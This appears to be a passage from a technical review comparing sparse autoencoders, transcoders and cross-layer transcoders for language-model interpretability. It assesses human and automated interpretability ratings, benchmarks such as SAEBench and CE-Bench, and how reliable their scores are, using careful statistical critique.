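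Sampling too many frequent features can also hide a difference. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein structures, tested whether stable features, those that reappear when an SAE is retrained, are easier to interpret. The researchers first compared the most and least stable features at matched activation frequencies and found no difference. The matching had placed both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no feature was clearly interpretable, so neither group could do much better than the other. They then divided their sample by frequency and concentrated on less frequent features. A comparison of SAE architectures that matched features only on high frequency could fail in the same way, so raters would need to judge several frequency bands separately.

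## Transcoders against sparse autoencoders, 2024 to 2025

All the SAEs compared so far were trained to reproduce an activation. A *transcoder* instead predicts the output of a model component, usually an MLP, from its input. A small blinded comparison in 2024 found no clear difference in interpretability between transcoder and SAE features. An automated comparison in 2025 found that a variant of the transcoder scored 4 to 15 percentage points higher than SAEs. The two studies used different kinds of SAE as the baseline, so they didn't make quite the same comparison.

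### A different training target

Let x be the vector that enters an MLP and MLP(x) the vector that leaves it. In June 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders with the loss

$$L_{TC}(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - TC(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

where z(x) is the list of feature activations and TC(x) is the transcoder's output. The encoder, activation function and decoder are the same as in a ReLU SAE, and only the target changes:

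| Dictionary | Encoder receives | Decoder should produce |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on MLP inputs | x | x |
| SAE on MLP outputs | MLP(x) | MLP(x) |
| Transcoder | x | MLP(x) |

An SAE on MLP inputs has to represent everything in those inputs, including information that doesn't affect the MLP's output. Representing that information doesn't help a transcoder, so it can use its features for whatever does affect the output.

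A transcoder may also separate cases that an SAE on MLP outputs would combine. Suppose an MLP adds the same vector after an open bracket and after an open quotation mark, to make a closing mark more likely. The SAE receives only that vector, so one feature would cover both cases. The transcoder's encoder receives the MLP's input, x, which probably differs between the two cases, so it may learn a feature for each. A rater might find the two narrower features easier to name.

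Dunefsky and colleagues wanted transcoders mainly for tracing computations. The direct effect of one transcoder feature on another in a later layer is roughly the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction. (This leaves out effects that pass through attention.) The dot product is the same for every text, whereas the connection between two SAE features on either side of an MLP changes with the input. Transcoders would therefore be better for tracing computations even if their features were only as readable as an SAE's.

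### Fifty features of each kind

For the human comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues drew 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both at layer 15 of Pythia-410M. They trained this SAE on MLP inputs, so that both encoders received the same vector. The two dictionaries had a similar L0 (44 and 48) and left the language model with almost the same prediction loss. The paper refers to "the human rater", so one person probably did all the rating. The rater saw each feature's strongest examples in shuffled order and did not learn which dictionary each feature came from until after finishing.

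| Rating | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Maybe interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

The gap between 82% and 76% could easily be due to chance. Fisher's exact test gives p = .62, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +22 percentage points. The difference in uninterpretable features isn't significant either (p = .36). If the ratings are scored as 2, 1 and 0, the transcoder scores 0.12 higher, which could also easily be due to chance (p = .27). That difference is close to the 0.13 by which gated SAEs beat ReLU SAEs.

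Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that transcoder features are "approximately as interpretable" as sparse autoencoder features, and that the result suggests no loss of interpretability from using transcoders. But the data are also compatible with transcoder features being moderately less interpretable or much more interpretable. With 50 features of each kind, the study could reliably detect an advantage for transcoders only if about 95% of their features were interpretable.

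The same table shows a clearer difference in how many interpretable features the rater marked as "context-free", meaning that they seemed to respond to one or two particular tokens whatever the surrounding text. The transcoder sample had 6 of these and the SAE sample had 16 (p = .03). Without them, the transcoder has 35 interpretable features and the SAE has 22 (p = .015). These tests are only suggestive, because nobody planned them before seeing the counts.

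The training target may explain this. An SAE has to reproduce the MLP's input, including information about the current token, whether or not the MLP uses it. Single-token features are easy to name, so they may have raised the SAE's total. Like Anthropic's complexity score, this count shows that two dictionaries can be about equally readable and still contain different kinds of features.

### Higher automated scores

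Gonçalo Paulo, Stepan Shabalin and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI published *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* in January 2025. They compared transcoders with SAEs trained on MLP *outputs*, using the TopK activation function throughout, and also introduced the *skip transcoder*:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{skip}\,x + b_2$$

The added term $W_{skip}\,x$ is a direct linear path from input to output. A transcoder with K active features can apply only a linear map of rank K or less to a given input, but matching the MLP's behaviour near that input may need a much higher rank. The skip path can represent the part of the MLP's behaviour that is the same linear map for every input, which leaves the features to represent the rest.

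The team trained each dictionary on 8 billion tokens. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and also did the scoring, with 500 features per dictionary for fuzzing and detection but only 50 for simulation. The last three columns give the skip transcoder's lead over the SAE:

| Model | K | Fuzzing, SAE (%) | Fuzzing, skip transcoder (%) | Fuzzing lead (points) | Detection lead (points) | Simulation lead |
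|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6 | 86.4 | 11.8 | 10.7 | 0.19 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8 | 86.9 | 15.1 | 13.9 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4 | 89.5 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2 | 85.7 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5 | 84.6 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 0.09 |

In Pythia-410M, the scorer made half as many fuzzing errors with the skip transcoder as with the sparse autoencoder. In Gemma 2 2B, the largest model, it made about a fifth fewer. The skip transcoder's advantage seems to shrink in larger models, but the models also differ in design and training data, and the dictionaries differ in size.

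Paulo and colleagues call transcoder features "significantly more interpretable" but give no standard errors or significance tests with these scores. The fuzzing differences are still too large to be sampling error. If scores varied between features with a standard deviation of 15 points, each difference would have a standard error of about 0.95 points. The lead on Gemma would then be more than four standard errors, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of about 0.27, and the lead on Pythia-410M would have a d of 0.74. The simulation results are less certain because, with 50 features and a standard deviation of 0.25, a lead of 0.09 or 0.10 could be chance, although all five differences point the same way.

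Most of the improvement does not depend on the linear skip path. In Pythia-160M with K = 32, an ordinary transcoder scored 85.4% on fuzzing, one point below the skip transcoder. But its output increased the language model's prediction loss by 1.23%, compared with 1.10% for the SAE and 0.73% for the skip transcoder. For the other three models, the team gives scores only for SAEs and skip transcoders, so those comparisons both change the target and add the skip path.

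The scores also exclude the skip path, an unexplained dense matrix whose analysis the team left to future work. A dictionary could in principle look more readable because the skip path handles the hard parts of the computation. The ordinary transcoder's score suggests that this effect is minor in Pythia-160M, but there is no such check for the larger models.

### Why only one study found a difference

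The automated study had ten times as many features of each kind and scored each feature on 100 examples instead of assigning one of three labels, so it could detect much smaller differences. But sample size may not fully explain why the results differ. Both studies included Pythia-410M, where the automated difference has a d of about 0.74 under the assumption above. The human ratings give a d of 0.22, with a 95% interval from about −0.17 to 0.61. The automated estimate lies outside that interval, but it would fall inside if the automated scores had a standard deviation of 20 points. A coarse or inconsistent rating scale would also make the effect look smaller.

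Differences in sparsity are an unlikely cause. Dunefsky and colleagues matched L0 closely, and Paulo and colleagues used the same K for each comparison. Sparsity also had little effect in their Pythia-160M results, where doubling K from 32 to 64 lowered the SAE's fuzzing score by only 2.8 points. The dictionaries had similar distributions of activation frequencies, so an excess of very frequent features in one of them probably isn't the cause either.

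Weak activations are a better candidate explanation. The human rater saw only the strongest examples, while the automated scorer judged examples from ten bands of activation strength. SAE explanations lost accuracy faster than transcoder explanations as activations weakened. A rater who never sees weak activations would miss this part of the difference.

The choice of baseline may matter just as much. Dunefsky and colleagues compared a transcoder with an SAE that took the same input, because a feature's activations depend entirely on its encoder. In the automated study, the transcoder's encoder took the MLP's input, while the SAE's took the MLP's output. The transcoder's higher scores could therefore come from learning to predict the MLP's output, or from using the MLP's input, where patterns in the text may be easier to recognise. In the second case, an SAE trained on MLP inputs might have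 done equally well.

A study could separate these explanations by training all three dictionaries at the same layer with the same K and showing raters the full range of activations. If the input SAE and the transcoder were rated equally interpretable, and both more so than the output SAE, the encoder's input would explain the result. If the transcoder were rated above both SAEs, the prediction target would be the more likely cause.

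Later papers have often relied on the 2025 finding without repeating the comparison. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) cites it as a reason for focusing on skip transcoders. *Circuit Insights* (2025) cites the two studies above, among other work, as evidence that transcoders "match or exceed" the interpretability of SAEs.

### A model with known neurons

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) tests the effect of the target differently. The researchers trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active on a token. Every MLP output was therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors, so they could measure how well each method recovered those vectors.

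They trained an SAE on the outputs of one MLP and a transcoder on the same MLP, each with 8,192 features and K = 8. For every true vector, they found the most similar dictionary direction, then averaged the cosine similarities, where 1 is a perfect match. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. The transcoder also scored higher with K = 4 and K = 16, and in BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions.

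This is surprising because the SAE had the easier task. It received the vector it had to reproduce, and a perfect solution was available to it. Korznikov and colleagues think an SAE can reach a low reconstruction error with directions that are convenient for reconstruction but that the model doesn't use. A transcoder has less freedom because its features must also activate under the right input conditions.

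The experiment supports a real effect of the transcoder's design, but nobody rated the learned features. The model's own neurons scored well in an automated test (0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same loss), so a dictionary that recovers them more closely is probably easier to read. The transcoder also has much the same form as this unusual MLP. Tests with other values of K show that it doesn't need an exact match, but the MLPs of ordinary language models are far less sparse, so the result may not carry over to them.

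*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) raises a related objection, that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", closely aligned with single neurons of the original MLP. If so, some of the readable units attributed to transcoders were already in the model. Studies that rate transcoder features would then need to compare them with the model's neurons under a similar sparsity limit, as well as with SAE features.

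### Cross-layer transcoders

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic made such a comparison as part of a test of cross-layer transcoders. Such a transcoder predicts the MLP output at layer ℓ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ contains the feature activations at layer ℓ′. An ordinary per-layer transcoder keeps only the term with ℓ′ = ℓ. The neuron baseline set every activation below a threshold to zero, which makes neurons sparser and, the team had found, easier to interpret.

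The team used two interpretability scores based on a language model. In one, Claude sees the examples that most strongly activate each of two random features and decides which feature a new text activates. Cross-layer transcoders beat per-layer ones on every measure, and both clearly beat the neurons. The team shows the scores in charts. It collected no blinded human ratings and wrote that "we still rely heavily on subjective evaluation in practice".

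*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that cross-layer transcoders are also generally sparser at a given reconstruction error, although they take more compute to train. Some of their advantage in readability could therefore come from sparsity. Their advantage in reconstruction may not hold in every model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two kinds had very similar effects on accuracy when they replaced the MLPs in a vision model.

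Ameisen and colleagues value cross-layer transcoders largely because they simplify the traced computation. For a prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. The per-layer version had a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1.

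The shorter account is easier to read but may be less accurate. In the per-layer version, the Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other over several layers, and the cross-layer version hid this interaction. If the language model does work that way, the shorter account is wrong about the mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports a more general version of this concern from Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors at Anthropic, that a transcoder can predict a model's output accurately without using the same internal mechanism. A rater judging one feature at a time would not notice the error, because every feature in the wrong account could still have a clear meaning.

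## Automated scores across many architectures, 2024 to 2026

The human studies of 2024 could detect only large differences between architectures. A language model can rate far more features than a person can, so automated scores should reveal smaller differences. Between 2024 and 2026, several teams used such scores to compare up to seven architectures at once. ReLU SAEs did worse in some of these comparisons, but the newer architectures usually scored about the same. Scores also change with L0, so an apparent difference between architectures can come from a difference in sparsity.

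### Anthropic's sort and contrastive tests

In August 2024, Anthropic published two tests in which Claude predicts a feature's activity directly from example texts, without writing an explanation first.

In the *sort test*, which Ameisen and colleagues later used on cross-layer transcoders, Claude decides which of two features a new text is more likely to activate. If one feature is active on texts about tennis and the other on recipes, Claude should assign a description of a backhand to the first. Guessing would be right half the time. The team had noticed that SAEs contain clusters of closely related features and wanted to know whether their meanings could be told apart. But to compare architectures, the team used a version that paired features at random. Two random features out of 260,000 rarely have similar meanings, so even a vague feature could pass.

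In the *contrastive test*, Claude writes two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves a given concept, such as the taste of coffee. The team then takes a feature that is active on just one of the sentences, shows Claude other texts that activate it, and asks which of the two sentences activated the feature. The researchers had often found that their interpretation of a feature fitted both sentences equally well, so Claude could only guess. For example, a "flower" feature might be active on a description of one kind of flower but not another. In a weighted version of the test, an answer counts for more when the activation is close to the feature's maximum, which reduces the influence of the weak activations that the architectures treat differently.

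The team ran these tests on six SAE variants, including one with the tanh penalty. By then, the tanh variant no longer produced unreadable frequent features. The newer designs came from published work on reducing shrinkage and removing weak activations. Anthropic applied the main change from each paper to its own training setup rather than replicating the original experiments. Its standard SAE had about 260,000 features and trained on 400 million tokens from a medium-sized model. Claude 3 Haiku was the judge.

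At equal reconstruction error, the new variants all scored better than ordinary ReLU SAEs and about the same as one another. The team warned against drawing conclusions from the small gaps between variants, because its evaluations "likely do not have the resolution" to separate them. It suggested that ease of use, or how reliably a variant scales to larger dictionaries, might matter more when choosing one.

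The way the team selected its metrics weakens the comparison with ReLU SAEs. To decide which of many candidate scores to trust, the team trained ordinary SAEs with different numbers of features and training tokens, then kept three scores that reliably improved as the loss (reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty) fell. The team would have discarded as unreliable any score by which features did not become easier to read at lower loss. The three scores are therefore not independent of the quantities that the new architectures were designed to improve.

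The selection used only ordinary SAEs, so a new architecture could still have scored badly. However, the team also took the new variants' success as validation of its method, and the same result can't be proof both that the variants are better and that the tests are sound.

Comparing SAEs at equal reconstruction error also favours the newer architectures, which reach a given error with a lower L0 and may score higher for that reason alone. This is still a benefit for someone who needs a certain reconstruction accuracy, but it doesn't show that the newer architectures' features would be clearer at the same L0.

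### Seven architectures in SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) trained and scored more than 200 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, at a middle layer of each. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, and their L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000. The suite includes ReLU, gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and three later architectures.

BatchTopK keeps the K × B largest activations across a batch of B tokens, so each token uses K features on average, and a complicated token can use more than a simple one. The *p-anneal* SAE starts training with an L1 penalty and gradually lowers the exponent on the activations, so that the penalty comes closer to counting active features. A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs each activation several times, first with a small part of its dictionary, then with larger parts that contain the smaller ones, and finally with all of it. Because the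 first features have to produce a rough reconstruction by themselves, they tend to represent general concepts. The Matryoshka SAEs in SAEBench also use BatchTopK.

The Matryoshka design addresses *feature absorption*, a problem caused by sparsity. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short". But if the "short" feature's direction also includes the information that the word starts with S, the SAE can leave the first feature off and use one active feature instead of two. The starts-with-S feature then has an exception that nobody would guess from its other examples.

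SAEBench computes its automated interpretability score using the variant of detection described earlier. The test sequences cover different activation strengths, so the score can reflect differences among weak activations.

Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics, particularly at an L0 between 40 and 200. The five were absorption and four tests of whether a few features can detect a known concept or change it without disturbing others. ReLU SAEs did worse than the other architectures on five metrics. Neither group of five included automated interpretability.

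Anthropic found ReLU SAEs less interpretable than the newer architectures when comparing them at equal reconstruction error. Karvonen and colleagues plotted scores against L0, which removes the newer architectures' sparsity advantage. That could explain why ReLU SAEs are not clearly worse on this measure in SAEBench, although the two teams also used different tests and models.

Dictionary size had a clearer effect. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, automated interpretability scores generally rose in every architecture, while absorption worsened in nearly all of them, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. A larger dictionary can therefore contain features that are easier to describe but have more unexplained exceptions.

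### How small a difference SAEBench can detect

Chanin (2026) tested SAEBench's metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. Rescoring one Gemma Scope SAE with five random seeds gave a mean interpretability score of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. On that basis, two SAEs scored once each need to differ by about 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points, for a reliable comparison. The JumpReLU study's human ratings were far less precise, and a gap had to be about 17 points to be reliably detectable.

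The threshold covers only the noise in scoring. Training an SAE again also changes its features, so Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants three times each and scored ten snapshots of every run. The variants differed only in the number of nested levels, from one to four. He then estimated how much of the variation in each metric came from the variant, the training run and the snapshot. Only seven of 34 metrics differed between variants by clearly more than chance would produce. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, and none measured automated interpretability. If a researcher trained each variant only once, the best-scoring variant could easily change after retraining.

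Chanin also found problems with two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs had led. SAEs scored lower on targeted probe perturbation the longer they trained. On spurious correlation removal, in a test using artificial data with known features, a perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. Matryoshka's advantage in absorption doesn't depend on either metric, but "best on five of eight" overstates the reliable evidence for the architecture.

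A consistent score may still measure the wrong thing. Chanin could check some metrics against the known features of the artificial data, but not automated interpretability, which needs real text. He also cites a 2026 paper by Korznikov and colleagues in which baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability scores. In 2024, Google DeepMind's random SAE scored well below trained ones, so the result probably depends on the baseline and the scoring procedure.

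### CE-Bench and its tuned agreement

A language-model judge costs money and can give different answers on different runs. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) replaces it with a calculation on 5,000 pairs of stories. The two stories in each pair describe the same subject in opposite ways. For "computer", one describes an enormously powerful machine and the other describes a device that can't add two numbers.

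The method averages every feature's activation over the tokens of each story, which gives two vectors, $V_1$ and $V_2$. It then calculates two quantities for each feature:

$$C = |V_1 - V_2|, \qquad D = |(V_1 + V_2) - I_{avg}|$$

Here $I_{avg}$ is the average of $V_1 + V_2$ over all the story pairs. A feature has a high C if it distinguishes the two stories, and a high D if it responds unusually to this subject. The SAE's score is

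$$\max(C) + \max(D) - 0.25\,S$$

where S is a sparsity term that appears to increase with the number of active features.

TopK and p-anneal scored highest among 36 SAEs from six architectures, all with 65,000 features and trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Gulko and colleagues say this closely matches SAEBench. They left out Matryoshka SAEs because they had no SAEBench interpretability scores for them.

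The agreement with SAEBench is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the team tuned its formula to produce it. It tried several weights for S and kept the one that agreed best:

| Weight on S | Pairs of SAEs in the same order as in SAEBench | Rank correlation with SAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 75.5% | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 77.3% | 0.71 |

Random rankings would put about half of the pairs in the same order. The first row is the fairest estimate of how far the two methods agree independently, though it may still be too high. The team also defended its use of the maximum by showing that it agreed with SAEBench better than two alternatives did. Averaging over features gave a correlation of 0.58, and counting features with unusual values gave 0.19. A stricter check would have been to tune the formula on some SAEs and measure agreement on others.

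Subtracting a sparsity penalty brings the rankings closer together, as the improvement from the first row to the last shows, which suggests that SAEBench's interpretability scores partly reflect L0. If the TopK and p-anneal SAEs were sparser on average, the penalty would also raise them in the architecture ranking.

Taking the maximum creates another difficulty, because the first two terms of the score depend on at most two features per story pair, the one with the highest C and the one with the highest D. An SAE with a few excellent features and thousands of meaningless ones could therefore do well in CE-Bench, whereas human raters judge randomly chosen features. Raw activation size may also affect the score. The paper describes rescaling C and D before taking the maximum, but the contrastive score in its worked example is 109.27, which seems to be an unscaled value. If the scores used raw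 values, shrinkage could lower the score of an L1-trained SAE without making any feature less clear.

### Why comparisons need to match L0

Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, show the effect of sparsity within a single architecture. They trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and scored them with SAEBench's method. Within each architecture, the activation rule differed only in K, the number of features it lets through, which was 32 or 128. In both architectures, the SAE with K = 128 had the lower interpretability score.

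A likely reason is that training with K = 128 makes a TopK SAE use 128 features on every token, and a BatchTopK SAE use 128 on average, even if fewer would describe the text. The weakest few may correct small reconstruction errors rather than represent anything in the text. They still count as active, so a judge is marked wrong for predicting that a feature is inactive when its concept is clearly absent from the text.

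Balagansky and colleagues tried to avoid this with *HierarchicalTopK*. An ordinary TopK SAE needs a good reconstruction only from all K active features together. HierarchicalTopK also needs one from the strongest feature alone, from the strongest two, and so on:

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ uses the j strongest features on that token. The design resembles a Matryoshka SAE, but a Matryoshka SAE nests fixed parts of its dictionary, and HierarchicalTopK nests whichever features are strongest on each token.

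A HierarchicalTopK SAE trained once with K = 128 had almost the same interpretability score whether it used 32 or 128 features per token. It reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately for each level, so it is a promising way to use more features without losing interpretability. But the team reports the scores only in a chart and notes that studies with human users are still needed. The comparison with TopK is also slightly uneven because the two TopK scores come from different dictionaries, while the two HierarchicalTopK scores come from the same dictionary with its weaker activations switched off or left on.

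If L0 affects scores within an architecture, comparing two architectures at different L0s can show a false difference between them. For example, if every architecture's score fell by 0.01 each time L0 doubled, an SAE with an L0 of 40 would score 0.02 higher than an equally good one with an L0 of 160, which exceeds Chanin's threshold of 0.016. Scoring more features would make the estimates more precise but would not remove this bias.

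For this reason, Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs of each architecture with L0 between 20 and 200 and comparing whole curves. One of their own charts averages scores over L0 values from 40 to 200, and they warn readers not to rank architectures by it because the mix of L0 values within that range differed between architectures. The average score in the JumpReLU paper's automated study had the same weakness.

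SAEs with the same L0 can still have very different numbers of frequent features, and the better architecture will usually have a lower reconstruction error. Plotting interpretability against both L0 and error would show whether an architecture's advantage comes from clearer features or from needing fewer of them.

### C2R and a human check of the judge

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extra penalty against absorption and *feature splitting*, in which several features share what could be one concept. An ordinary sparsity penalty can't prevent splitting. Suppose a concept is present on 100 tokens with a strength of 1. One feature could represent it on all 100, or two features could each represent it on 50. Either way, the number of active features per token and the sum of all activations are the same.

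C2R instead measures each feature's activations across the whole batch, by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root. If every activation is 1, one feature active on all 100 tokens gives a penalty of √100 = 10, while two features active on 50 each give 2 × √50, or about 14.1. Training therefore favours keeping the concept in one feature. The penalty applies only to pairs of features with similar directions, and grows with their similarity, to avoid merging unrelated concepts.

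Jin and colleagues added this penalty to BatchTopK and compared the result with ordinary BatchTopK, Matryoshka and OrtSAE, which discourages features from having similar directions. All had 65,536 features and K = 100, and the team scored 128 features from each SAE. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B they trained every architecture five times:

| Architecture | Interpretability score (95% interval) | Absorption |
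|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.931 ± 0.010 | 0.191 |
| Matryoshka | 0.931 ± 0.012 | 0.036 |
| OrtSAE | 0.930 ± 0.008 | 0.082 |
| C2R | 0.931 ± 0.005 | 0.066 |

The interpretability scores differ by at most 0.0014, about a tenth of Chanin's threshold, but BatchTopK has five times as much absorption as Matryoshka. The interpretability score does not reflect this difference because a feature for words starting with S looks clear to a judge who doesn't have to explain why it is inactive on "short". Some of the random test sequences could contain such a word, but most would not.

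In other settings, with one training run per architecture, the order keeps changing:

| Model and training data | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE | C2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.932 | 0.941 | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, twice as much text | 0.931 | 0.887 | 0.907 | 0.930 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, more varied text | 0.921 | 0.912 | 0.920 | 0.942 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 20 | 0.922 | 0.928 | 0.921 | 0.933 |
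| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | 0.941 | 0.955 | 0.927 | 0.944 |

Matryoshka has the highest score on Llama and the lowest in two of the Gemma settings. The intervals from the repeated runs imply that a single BatchTopK run typically differs from the average by about 0.008, so a gap of 0.02 between two single runs could be chance. C2R ranks first or second every time, which would have a 1 in 32 chance of happening if the order were random. This hints at a small advantage, but the five repeated runs don't show one, and the team claims only that C2R doesn't affect interpretability.

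One of the team's ablations shows that a high interpretability score can be misleading. When the researchers applied the penalty to pairs of features without checking whether their directions were similar, the interpretability score rose to 0.987, the highest in the ablation. But the resulting SAE also had the worst reconstruction in the ablation, and a measure of how well it preserves the language model's output fell from 0.963 to 0.844.

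The paper also compares GPT-5-mini, the judge in its main experiments, with human annotators. Three people with high-school-level English each evaluated 30 features from BatchTopK and C2R SAEs. For each feature, they read activating examples, wrote an explanation, and predicted whether the feature would be active on 15 new texts, making 450 predictions per person. On average, 97.3% of their answers matched GPT-5-mini's. The correlation between human and automated scores was 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators.

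The agreement is high even allowing for chance. If people and the model each marked a third of the texts at random, they would agree about 56% of the time. The correlation is lower because most features probably had nearly perfect scores. A mismatch rate of 2.7% is about 12 answers out of 450, but one changed answer moves a feature's score by almost 7 percentage points, so a few disagreements can considerably change how the features rank.

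Jin and colleagues present this as a validation of the judge, and it is good evidence that GPT-5-mini performs the task much as people do. It doesn't compare the architectures, because the paper doesn't give separate human scores for BatchTopK and C2R. With about 15 features each, such scores could have revealed only a very large difference. The task's limitations also remain, because the annotators saw the same kinds of texts as the model and so had no better chance of noticing absorption.

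### Features that miss the texts they should match

A rating based on activating texts can't show how often a feature fails to activate when it should. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They define *sensitivity* as the probability that a feature is active on texts similar to its known examples. For each feature, they showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples and asked it to write ten similar texts. If seven of the ten activated the feature, its sensitivity was 0.7. The method doesn't use a written explanation of the feature, so a bad description can't lower the score.

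A feature could also score badly because the generated texts were poor imitations. To check this, annotators judged 102 texts without knowing their source. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. The two groups had only 62 and 24 texts, so the true gap could be considerably larger than four points. Still, the annotators called only one of the 62 failed texts unrelated, so most failures seem to come from the feature rather than the generated text.

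In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, sensitivity correlated at only 0.24 with automated interpretability. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. A rater could give any of these features the top score and then wrongly conclude that a text did not contain the concept because the feature was inactive.

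Tian and colleagues also compared sensitivity across SAEBench's seven architectures. ReLU SAEs had the lowest sensitivity on Gemma 2 2B and were among the lowest on Pythia-160M. The results for the other architectures were too noisy to support strong claims about their order. The test excluded about 35% of the features in these SAEs because they were rare or stopped responding when the team shortened their examples. If that share differed between architectures, the comparison covers slightly different kinds of features in each.

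Sensitivity fell with dictionary size and rose with L0, the opposite of the pattern for interpretability scores. The Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 features had an average sensitivity of 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Larger and sparser dictionaries thus tend to have features that are easier to describe but less reliable as detectors. Among SAEs with an L0 close to 80, sensitivity declined with size in all seven architectures, including Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed to prevent problems of this kind.

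## How much of a score comes from the scoring procedure

Automated scores depend partly on choices that have nothing to do with the SAE. Papers differ in the texts they use, the explainer, and the examples given to the explainer. Van der Ben and colleagues found that these choices together accounted for more variation than the architecture did. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between papers, but a weaker reason to distrust comparisons that use the same procedure for every SAE.

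### Four choices and three architectures

The team studied SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland. It calculated simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores, always with Gemini Flash as the scorer. Most experiments started from a BatchTopK SAE with K = 160 and changed one thing at a time:

| What changed | Versions |
|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile (which the SAEs were trained on), C4 web pages, Wikipedia, GitHub code |
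| Draw | Five random selections of ten texts from the 100 that activate a feature most strongly |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o-mini |
| Wording | The original explanation and three paraphrases |
| Architecture | BatchTopK, Matryoshka, ReLU |

Each corpus had 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens. The team aimed for about 250 features per condition and got between 100 and 267.

### Reliability in a small example

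The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of score variance that comes from stable differences between features:

$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{between}}{\sigma^2_{between} + \sigma^2_{within}}$$

The within-feature variance measures how much one feature's score changes when the procedure changes. Suppose researchers score four features, then score them again with a new draw of examples. The table gives two possible outcomes for the second draw:

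| Feature | First draw | Second draw, stable | Second draw, unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the stable case, each score changes by 0.1. The within-feature variance is 0.005, the between-feature variance is about 0.054, and the ICC is 0.92. In the unstable case, each score changes by 0.4, the within-feature variance is 0.08, and the ICC is −0.5. An estimated ICC can be negative when two scores for the same feature differ more than scores for different features do. In practice, a negative value means the score provides no stable information about individual features. Van der Ben and colleagues call an ICC of at least 0.75 good and one below 0.5 poor.

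A *variance decomposition* divides the variance among several sources. Suppose an SAE with another architecture has equally unstable features but averages 0.6 in every draw. The variance between the two averages, 0.5 and 0.6, is 0.005. If the within-feature variance is 0.08, the decomposition attributes 94% of the total to the draw and 6% to the architecture, even though the second SAE's average is 0.1 higher in either draw.

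### Unreliable scores for single features

These are the ICCs that the team measured, with Pythia first and Apertus second in each cell:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
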